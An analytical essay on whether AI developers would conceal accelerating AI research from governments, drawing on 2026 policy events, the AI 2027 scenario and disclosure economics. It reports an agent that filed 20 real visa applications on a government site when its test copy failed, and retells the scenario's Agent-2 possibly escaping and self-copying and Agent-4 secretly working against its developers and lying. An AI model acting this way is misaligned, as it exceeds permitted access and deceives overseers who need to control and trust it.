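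It is hard to tell what triggered the order. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's national-security concern. The order named two models rather than Anthropic's research, and it came just after one of them went on general sale, which suggests that officials were worried about what people could do with a released product. But on 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei published an essay on AI policy that, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), asked for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated AI research. Nothing shows that the essay influenced the order, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing the government's reasons.

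The order also shows that export controls can affect internal deployment. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the two models, as did its customers. If the government learned that a powerful unreleased model was speeding up a company's research, it could try to use the same power to keep the company's foreign researchers from using it. For a company with many foreign researchers, this is a more realistic reason to fear disclosure than nationalization.

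In the autumn, officials were mostly responding to incidents. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

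Trump had announced a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force told developers to report incidents immediately. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

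Two days later, Clayton went a little further, saying that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, the Hindustan Times reports. The charter also calls for a study of the possible harm from excessive regulation. The task force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in February 2027.

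On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the limits or oversight its operator has set. An AI system that made its operators' research five times faster while doing exactly what they asked would not meet this definition. But the practices also cover models that companies have never released, so a research system that misbehaved could bring officials' attention to work the company had kept quiet.

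The Justice Department's task force, which it announced on 5 November, is even less relevant to the question of state takeover. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body concerned with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The department also wants it to support innovation without burdensome regulation.

### Jobs and wealth

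Proposals for public ownership have mostly been motivated by a different concern, which is who will profit from AI. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump told reporters the public could become partners in the AI revolution, and called this "a beautiful thing". Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a stake. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) adds that under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and that Anthropic was staying out of it.

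Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. According to Steven Boykey Sidley in the Daily Maverick, Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on certain companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens. Unlike a small non-voting stake, this would give the state real influence over how the companies are run. Congress would have to pass the bill.

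The government set a precedent when it took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Sidley says governments may want stakes in AI companies too, because taxpayers paid for much of the early research and the public will bear many of the costs if AI disrupts the economy. He puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion. Acceleration might make the companies richer and the demands for stakes stronger, but a company that hid its progress multiplier could still attract these demands because investors, journalists and politicians can see what it is worth.

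A government stake can also suit the company. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. Kalash thinks a small public stake could be cheaper for a large AI company than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up, and calls it possible "political insurance". If he is right, some developers would welcome such a stake as a way to avoid harsher state control. Silence about acceleration would then be only one of several ways to limit that control, and perhaps not the best one.

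### Acceleration itself

Few of the year's events were responses to acceleration, although developers talked about it openly. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and argued that companies should slow down. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

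Of the government's actions in 2026, the accord seems the most likely to have been a response to talk of acceleration. But it also followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, and it deals with how companies supervise their models rather than how fast they do research. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, but officials only set dates when they met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and their boards' committees would aim to review compliance by the end of January.

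On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) publicly proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the plan would let the government block unsafe models and could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies usually have reasons to resist such rules, so his proposal is evidence that at least one developer does not fear every form of state control. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

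Politicians did not rush to take over the labs. Sacks had warned in June that labs were inviting nationalization, but in December he objected when a lab requested a much milder form of control. He called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its rules and startups could not. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan.

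Some legislators wanted to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. The ban would depend on how capable a system is, regardless of how fast the research moved. But a company with rapidly accelerating research would probably reach the limit sooner, and would have more reason to hide how close it was.

Thierer notes that calls for nationalization appeared after the launch of ChatGPT, and again after Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Commentators and politicians made these calls in response to what the models could do, rather than officials using their powers. The calls give Sacks's warning some support, but less than an actual seizure would.

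The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against the premise that officials would take control if they saw acceleration, at least at the speed developers were then describing. It is weaker evidence about a much larger speed-up. Stalin received secret reports about the bomb for years but made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. Officials who ignore an essay about recursive self-improvement might likewise react very differently to an AI system that visibly did a year's research in a month.

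### What officials already know

Officials have heard of the acceleration, since Amodei has described it in public and his November essay asks Congress to legislate about it. But they may not know how large it is. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research wants the government to get much better visibility quickly, through reports on how much of the AI development process companies have automated. There would be little need for such reports if officials already had the figures. Clayton has also said that he wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed at each step.

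Officials may also disbelieve the claims. Ackerman writes that many people suspect AI companies of making frightening forecasts to impress investors before selling shares. A government that thinks a company is exaggerating has little reason to seize it. For a company that fears takeover, the most dangerous disclosure may therefore be a figure that an outside auditor has confirmed, rather than an executive's essay. Such a company could talk freely about the speed of its research while resisting outside checks.

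### Does silence delay control?

A company that stays silent about acceleration hides only one of the things that lead governments to intervene. Officials can still see its released models, its market value and any refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms. An accident can also expose a secret research system at the worst time. The visa applications reached a government website, so the State Department could have found them even if Anthropic had said nothing.

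A company that stays quiet to prevent nationalization can also strengthen the case for it by giving critics more reason to distrust the company. Ackerman complains that most people can't see into the AI labs, so they can't tell whether the companies are committing fraud or building something that could cause human extinction. He treats this as one more reason not to trust the labs' owners.

The largest risk of silence is that officials discover the secret later. Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance of a takeover if it reveals its acceleration and a 10% chance if it hides the acceleration successfully. If officials find out, they will trust the company less, and the chance rises to 40%. With an even chance of discovery, hiding carries an overall risk of 25%, compared with 20% for disclosure. In this example, silence is safer only if the chance of discovery is less than one in three.

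These numbers are invented, but they show what the company would have to estimate. A small team with no customers and no outside auditors might keep its secret for years. A large developer has thousands of employees and agents that sometimes act outside their instructions, and its government has already said it will not tolerate late incident reports. For such a company, silence could easily make a takeover more likely.

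## Who knows what in the AI 2027 scenario

No event in 2026 shows how officials would treat a developer whose research ran 25 or 50 times faster than usual, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a company in a detailed fictional scenario. The company, OpenBrain, discloses selectively, telling the White House a great deal, Congress and the public very little, and Britain nothing for months.

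Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable. The team worked through one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and discarded several drafts. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which a small group of people keeps control.

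The forecast dates have changed since April 2025. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

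Kokotajlo and his co-writers call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They based the story up to 2026 largely on existing trends. For 2027 they relied much more on guesswork, and they think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories. Writing a story can show whether a company's motives and choices fit together, and can reveal practical details that a general argument would miss. The story isn't evidence of how likely those choices are, because the writers picked each one.

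*AI 2027* puts a single American company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of everyone else. This matters a great deal for secrecy because it gives the White House an obvious favourite. If two American companies were level, officials could play them off against each other, and OpenBrain's strategy might not work. The critic quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that the story's details consistently flatter OpenAI and America, and that readers learn from the plot that it matters who builds superintelligence first. Kokotajlo and his co-writers say they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything.

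### The scenario month by month

OpenBrain's Agent-1 is on sale by 2026. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, Agent-3 in March and Agent-4 in September. The table gives OpenBrain's progress multiplier and what each audience has or knows. Kokotajlo and colleagues rarely say what domestic rivals know, so that column contains little information.

| Month in 2027 | Progress multiplier | Public | White House | Allies | Domestic rivals | China |
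|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | Has Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it | Some officials know what Agent-2 can do | Know nothing of Agent-2's full abilities | Outside the secret | Has spies who know about Agent-2 |
| March | 4 | No change | Has had a briefing on Agent-2 | No change | Outside the secret | Has stolen Agent-2 |
| June | 10 | No change | President has seen an early Agent-3 | Britain and the EU remain uninformed | Outside the secret, though some of their staff live with OpenBrain's | Has one spy left, who passes on research methods |
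| August | 25 | Has Agent-3-mini and OpenBrain's claim to have built AGI | Sees that AI now dominates AI research | Closest intelligence allies get limited access to Agent-3 | Have released systems close to OpenBrain's from January | Knows Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4, but loses its last spy |
| September | 50 | Doesn't know about Agent-4 | May or may not know that staff distrust Agent-4 | Have only glimpses of older models | Not described | Is two months behind |
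| October | Not given | Learns of Agent-4 from a newspaper | Joins the company's management | Realise how little they had seen | Not described | Joins calls for a pause |

In July, domestic rivals release systems close to the one OpenBrain had in January. If each multiplier in the table held until the next one, OpenBrain made as much progress in those six months as human researchers alone would have made in 28. In September alone, it makes more than four years' worth of human-only progress.

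### Keeping Agent-2 back

In January, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. The test does not show that it would want to. The company decides not to release Agent-2 to the public yet, supposedly because of the dangers. AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and says the company actually wants to focus on internal research.

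A footnote in *AI 2027* gives two more ordinary reasons for the delay. Agent-2 is still improving quickly with further training, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product. Companies also often take a few months to release a model after getting internal results, partly to test it for dangerous behaviour. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander similarly expects companies to release few new models while AI research is accelerating, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up further.

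The danger is real, but OpenBrain is using it as a pretext. Another footnote, about early 2026, explains why the excuse is strange. Safety researchers had worried for years about AI systems that could automate AI research, mainly because a company might use them internally and progress so fast that people could no longer keep up with the progress or make it safe. OpenBrain cites the same ability as a reason not to inform the public. But withholding the model leaves fewer people watching and does not reduce that danger, because OpenBrain's own researchers keep using it.

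Withholding a model helps against misuse by hackers or terrorists. Yet in July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is more capable than Agent-2 in many ways and which outside evaluators have just found extremely dangerous. After one evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs effective instructions for making them. The company can argue that terrorists can't get much out of a model that runs on OpenBrain's servers and resists manipulation. It could have made a similar argument for releasing Agent-2, but by July the competition had changed.

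OpenBrain wants to beat both China and its American rivals, so preventing a race is not why it stays quiet. In the story, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, before Agent-2 exists, because its leaders can see that they are falling behind. Silence in January 2027 would have come too late to calm them, even without spies.

### Telling the White House

OpenBrain allows only a small group of people to know everything about Agent-2. According to a footnote, the group includes 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Of the staff, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment. Of the officials, 15 are from the White House, 5 are from the government's AI Safety Institute, and the rest are from the defence, energy and cybersecurity agencies. Several Chinese spies are also in the project.

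In February OpenBrain formally presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the executive branch is basically the only body that can stop OpenBrain, and that it "might find out anyway and be displeased." The leaders' decision matches the made-up calculation in the previous section, where a company that is likely to be found out does better by telling officials first.

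According to a footnote, OpenBrain worries less about Congress and the courts because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Congress is poorly informed partly because OpenBrain doesn't brief it. The footnote adds that the White House can, in return, cut red tape, help with security, override state laws, and perhaps even slow down OpenBrain's competitors.

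The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, and a staffer writes a memo with options from doing nothing new to full nationalization. The president listens to his advisers from the technology industry, who say that nationalization would ruin the company that is producing the benefits. He puts off any major action and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

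Government control still grows, one step at a time:

- In February, after China steals Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.
- In May, the defence contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with AI safety concerns, the last group because they might become whistleblowers.
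- In August, the White House makes OpenBrain restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees.
- In October, officials join a committee that manages the company together with its executives.

Only the August measures are mainly a response to acceleration. Officials had easily dismissed a research speed-up of two or three times as something like having good personal assistants. At 25 times, they start to consider whether a six-month lead could leave a rival country defenceless. The scenario therefore partly supports the premise that officials would act if they saw acceleration, but they do so only once it is enormous, and even then they don't take the company away from its owners.

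OpenBrain's domestic rivals have the most to fear from the state. In August the White House makes a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead comes under threat. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, though the government might win them over by bringing them into the project.

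In the slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of the plan in November. In return for positions in the merged project, the leaders of the five largest trailing companies accept token payments for their computing power and don't sue. OpenBrain gains the chips but loses some independence, because its leaders now share power with officials and former competitors. A company that disliked any state control would still have reason to regret being open about its progress.

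Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that once AI becomes good at hacking, governments will be under intense pressure to step in, and AI companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners, by which he means private businesses that the state watches closely. He doesn't predict full nationalization.

OpenBrain manages the risk of a government takeover by being candid with the president, but it is much more candid about what its models can do than about whether it can control them. In August the president asks whether the AI systems are on his side, and the company reassures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. In September its own researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them and write an internal memo. AI 2027 doesn't say whether the president sees the memo before a newspaper gets it.

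A company that wants government support could easily leave out doubts about whether its AI is obedient. News of a powerful hacking tool makes the company more valuable to the government, but those doubts might lead the government to shut the tool down. Officials who rely on a developer's briefings could therefore know about its acceleration and still misjudge the danger.

### Britain, rivals and the public

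Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment. But OpenBrain defined "deployment" as external release, so it can use Agent-2 and Agent-3 internally for months without breaking the agreement. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. Stix and colleagues, writing two weeks after the scenario came out, count internal use as deployment, and an agreement with that definition would have covered both models.

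In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3, because it wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China. By then China has known about Agent-2 for at least seven months and has stolen it, so it learned more than America's closest allies did, and earlier. Similarly, Stalin knew more about the American atomic bomb project than most of Congress did.

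In July the trailing American companies release their own systems, realise that they are becoming uncompetitive, and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They are too late, because OpenBrain's private briefings have already won the president's support. The race-avoidance argument predicts that rivals who learn they are behind will speed up or cut corners, but in the scenario they turn to the government first. AI 2027 gives no evidence that real companies would do this, though a company that expected to lose would have an obvious reason to try.

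OpenBrain responds to its rivals by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini. It had kept its progress quiet while that helped it compete, and it makes its progress public as soon as publicity helps more. Investors put billions into startups that build on AI models, but 25% of people approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

In May, most academics, politicians, officials and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, and secrecy is only part of the reason. Few of them have access to the newest systems, and the idea of imminent superintelligence sounds like science fiction. According to one footnote, most people, including most experts, seem to have underestimated AI progress over the previous decade too, when companies were hiding much less. According to another, people may adjust their sense of what is reasonable only enough to stay slightly ahead of what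 already exists.

In July, OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI and releases Agent-3-mini to the public. Enthusiasts celebrate, sceptics list the tasks the model fails, and nobody agrees on what is happening. Telling the public that a company has reached AGI may do little if people can't check the claim or don't know what would follow from it. The announcement also omits the most useful number, the research multiplier, which was 10 in June. From that, people would have learned that OpenBrain was making almost a year of algorithmic progress every month.

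### The leak

In October a whistleblower gives the memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The public learns that Agent-4 exists, that it might help people make biological weapons and could automate most office jobs, and that its own developers have doubts about it. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and alignment researchers. Foreign allies discover that they had been seeing obsolete models, and European leaders accuse America of creating a rogue AI.

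In May, OpenBrain removed people it thought likely to become whistleblowers, but someone still leaked the memo about a month after Agent-4 appeared. A month was a long time by then because Agent-4 was running AI research about 50 times faster than people could alone. It already handled much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

The White House has known about OpenBrain's progress since at least February, but it tells the public that the company was previously out of control and that the government has now established the necessary oversight. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, and drop the idea after employees protest. The company's candour towards the president protects it from nationalization in February, but he still blames it once voters are angry. A developer that confides in officials depends on them to defend the arrangement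 when others hear about it.

The leak also changes who examines the evidence. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its team five times larger. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies, which finally persuades the company to shut the model down. This outcome is invented, but it reflects the idea that a small team under pressure to keep going is likely to miss things. Alexander suggests that requiring companies to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, would provide part of the same benefit without a leak. He thinks this could raise the number of people checking a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

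### Hiding from the state as well

A company that feared nationalization more than OpenBrain does might try to hide its acceleration from the White House too. Automated research would help because it needs fewer people, and because AI workers can't go home or talk to journalists. The company can also read everything they write and erase their memories. It could use AI to monitor its remaining staff, keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive teams, and give each employee only the information their job requires.

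Datacentres are too big to hide, but they may not reveal much, because one that serves customers looks the same from the outside as one used for AI research. To detect the research, an outsider would have to estimate how much computing power the company's public products need and notice that the company owns far more. The company could make that estimate harder by selling small, cheap models while keeping most of its chips for research.

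Money is a bigger obstacle. A developer needs investors, who usually want to see products and growing sales. It could fund itself with income from weaker models, as OpenBrain largely does, or by selling limited access to a few rich customers such as trading firms. But someone would have to approve enormous spending on research the company refused to describe.

A whistleblower might struggle to be believed, because after years of exaggerated claims about AI, a message that a company's models are massively speeding up its research could sound like advertising. Internal documents or records of the models at work would be more convincing, and in AI 2027, OpenBrain's whistleblower succeeds with a memo. A cynical company could also spread false leaks in advance, so that people would be tired of such stories when a true one appeared.

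Sceptics doubt that there would be a sudden jump in progress to hide. They expect research to speed up gradually, with competitors close behind and cheap models doing most of what expensive ones can. They think no company would then gain enough from secrecy to give up customers and publicity. And if only one or two companies could pull far ahead, governments would know which ones to watch.

Progress that looks gradual to a company's staff can look sudden to customers, who see only the released models. If a developer with a multiplier of 10 released a model every six months, each release would bring five years of progress at the human-only rate. The first such release would reveal the acceleration, so to keep it secret, the company would have to stop releasing its best models or deliberately sell weak ones.

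A company that hid its AI progress from Washington would also have to face foreign spies without government help. In the scenario, OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 and gets military help with security because it can call the White House. A company that had kept Agent-2 secret from its own government would have to either reveal the model after failing to prevent its theft or hide the theft as well.

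## How each motive distorts what outsiders infer

Unlike readers of *AI 2027*, who see everything that OpenBrain hides, people outside a real company have to infer what is happening from what it says and leaves unsaid. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modeling a seller who knows more about a product than the buyers do. Their best-known result is that the seller gains nothing by keeping quiet, because buyers draw the right conclusion from the silence. That result requires strict conditions, and an AI developer with a research speed-up to hide doesn't meet most of them.

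### Why silence can read as bad news

Suppose a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and knows how many are inside. The seller may say as much or as little as they like, but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that if the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer will assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three." Likewise, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer assumes the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

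Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may hide some or describe them vaguely, but he may not misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

For this to work, buyers must be able to check a claim easily, or the law must punish false ones. Making the claim must cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has the information. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" isn't specific enough. An AI company's statement that its staff used a model "substantially internally" is also too vague to verify.

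Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable. A journalist with room for three figures from a long risk report is in a similar position, but may not know which figures the company would consider favourable.

People disagree about whether acceleration is good news, and an investor may welcome a speed-up that alarms an official. Bond and Zeng's *Silence is Safest* (2018) studies people who don't disclose because they are unsure what their audience wants. It also cites research in which restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings don't display them, while others with fairly good ratings do so to stand out from worse ones. Those who stay silent may therefore be at the top of the range as well as the bottom.

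When companies want officials to believe that their research is moving at an ordinary pace, Grossman's reasoning implies that a silent company is fast rather than slow, because slow companies would prove that they were slow. But a slow company would have to prove that it had no hidden speed-up. Milgrom's result assumes that buyers can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and officials can't check that without access to a company's internal systems. Investors might also leave a company that proved how slow it was. Slow companies therefore have reasons to keep quiet, so officials can't tell which silent companies are fast.

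### When silence loses its meaning

In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory, such as the harm a company suffers when competitors use what it reveals. Outsiders can then no longer tell whether a silent manager has bad news or has good news that isn't good enough to be worth the cost (Zhu 2015, *Discretionary Disclosure*, seminar slides on Verrecchia's paper).

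Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples up to 100, and labelling it costs the seller the value of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than about 20 apples will stay silent, and buyers will value an unlabelled box at about 10 apples. A seller with exactly 20 gains nothing from a label, because 20 minus the cost of 10 equals the 10 that an unlabelled box would bring. If a label costs 25 apples, everyone with fewer than 50 stays silent. If it costs 50, practically nobody labels a box, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

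A developer that fears a race or a takeover expects disclosure to do serious harm, so it may say nothing about a speed-up that it would otherwise be proud to announce. Zhu suggests that some companies may report their results late because the expected harm has fallen. Rivals who have already found their own way to automate research have less to learn from an announcement, so a company that wants to avoid a race may speak once they have caught up. A company that fears takeover may become less willing to speak over time, because a tenfold speed-up is likely to alarm officials more than a twofold one, whatever its rivals have done.

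Zhu's slides also mention a harm that grows as the news departs further from what the market expects. Suppose announcing a multiplier earns a company 10 points of investor goodwill for each step above 1, but does harm equal to 2 points times the square of the number of steps. A multiplier of 4 is three steps up, so it brings 30 points of goodwill and 18 of harm. A multiplier of 7 brings 60 points of goodwill and 72 of harm. The two are equal at 6, so the company would announce any figure below 6 and hide any figure above it. Outsiders would see the published numbers rise for a while and then stop.

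*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't change their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. Suppose 100 sellers each have one product, half the products are good, and one test in five is inconclusive. The 40 sellers with good results announce them. The 40 with bad results stay silent, as do the 20 with no result, 10 of whom have good products. A buyer should therefore think a silent seller's product has a one in six chance of being good. If every test worked, the chance would be zero.

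No company can run the comparison that defines the progress multiplier, so an AI developer can believably say it doesn't know its multiplier, even if its staff have a fair idea of it.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two cases in one model, where each company knows its own cost of disclosure and outsiders can only guess it. The model gives Verrecchia's result if the cost is the same for every company, and Dye's if it is either zero or infinite, because having nothing to disclose works like an infinite cost. When costs are low, or when outsiders are very unsure what a company is worth, more uncertainty about the costs makes disclosure less likely. Something similar may happen with AI developers, because outsiders who don't know whether a company fears its rivals, the government or neither have trouble treating its silence as a bad sign.

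Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a lot between companies. Managers also volunteered a good deal of bad news, which the simpler models rule out. These findings concern earnings, not research speed, but they suggest that real companies don't follow a simple rule that outsiders could reverse to infer what they are hiding.

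Harm from disclosure doesn't guarantee silence either. In the same model, if disastrous values are common enough, outsiders think so badly of a silent company that it discloses despite moderate harm to itself. A silent developer might likewise disclose if officials came to believe it could be hiding something catastrophic.

### Silence by numbers

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, AI strongly accelerates research at 30. Of the other 70, 49 (70%) say nothing about the speed of their research, because they have little to report or don't like to discuss it.

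If companies see strong acceleration as something to boast about, few of the 30 that have it will keep quiet. Suppose 20% (6 companies) do. There are then 55 silent companies, 6 of them with strong acceleration. An outsider who started with an estimate of 30% should lower it to about 11% for a company that stays silent.

Now suppose companies want to hide strong acceleration, and 80% of the 30 that have it keep quiet. Then 24 of the 73 silent companies have it, or about 33%. This estimate is only slightly above 30%, because the other companies are nearly as quiet. Even if all 30 stayed silent, it would rise only to 38%.

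An official who is wrong about the motive could therefore be off by a factor of three. One who thinks the two cases are equally likely should expect 15 of the 30 to be silent, which gives an estimate of about 23%. That is below the starting estimate, even though silence from a company with a reason to hide should have raised the estimate slightly.

A change in behaviour is more informative than constant silence. Suppose 100 companies have published a productivity figure every quarter, and 15 of the 30 with strong acceleration stop, along with 7 of the other 70. An outsider who sees a company stop should raise the estimated probability that it has strong acceleration from 30% to 68%. Flerov drew this kind of conclusion in 1942 from the missing physics papers. A careful developer can avoid this signal by never reporting regularly, or by changing what it measures so often that nobody can tell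 when a series ends.

### The same silence in public

A developer that stays quiet only to avoid a race has no reason to mislead its own government. It may even want officials to know, since they could restrain the other companies as well. Its main worry about a confidential briefing would be a leak.

A developer that fears a state takeover needs to hide the speed-up from officials and voters instead. Field and colleagues found some grounds for this fear: in seven of their 25 interviews, researchers suggested that governments might step in to stop companies from keeping research-capable AI to themselves. One researcher at a frontier company predicted that "the FBI would raid them", while others expected gradual regulation. When participants talked about companies keeping models internal, they generally meant hiding them from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. Their forecasts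 of more internal use are therefore weak evidence about whether companies will try to hide anything from the state.

A company that fears a takeover also has a reason to stress human direction when it describes its work, because an official deciding whether to intervene will care about who is in charge. The statement "Our researchers decide what to study, and AI systems help them carry it out" could be true whether AI speeds up the company's research by a factor of 1.2 or 5. A company that worries only about a race gains little from such wording, because rivals care more about how much faster the work goes than about who is in charge.

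A company can also choose its measure of progress to stay within a named threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra oversight once AI has more than doubled the speed of a company's progress, and AI has tripled the speed of the company's progress on algorithms. If half of its ordinary progress comes from adding computing power, which hasn't sped up, its overall progress is only twice as fast. By reporting the overall figure, the company can truthfully say it hasn't crossed the threshold. A reader applying Grossman's logic would take "no more than double" to mean exactly double, but only if they knew the company wanted a low estimate. If many companies reported figures just below the same threshold, that would suggest they were worried about the rule.

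These differences are hard to see from outside. A press release reaches rivals, officials and voters at once, so a company that wants to keep something from any one of these groups has to keep it out of public statements altogether. Both motives therefore produce much the same public silence, and the clearest differences are in private. A company that fears a race might give a regulator its full figures, while one that fears state takeover might show them only to investors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Officials who are briefed can't tell whether the briefing is complete.

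### Claiming too much

Some motives instead favor disclosure or exaggeration. Bertomeu and colleagues note that a company can deter competition by disclosing a strong advantage. In some of the race models, a follower that learns it is far behind takes fewer risks, which gives a leader a reason to exaggerate its lead. A developer might claim a multiplier of 5 when it has 2, hoping that smaller competitors will give up and sell products based on its models instead.

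The claim works only if rivals believe it, and they have no way to test it. Exaggeration could also be dangerous when the rival is a state. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive military lead could push others to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A government might respond the same way to an invented lead if it believed the claim.

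Companies also boast to raise money. Some of the more sceptical researchers in Field and colleagues' study said that frontier companies answer to investors rather than academic reviewers, and so have an incentive to overpromise and exaggerate what their systems can do. A developer can boast to investors and reassure officials without lying to either, for example by telling investors that AI writes most of its code and telling officials that people choose every project.

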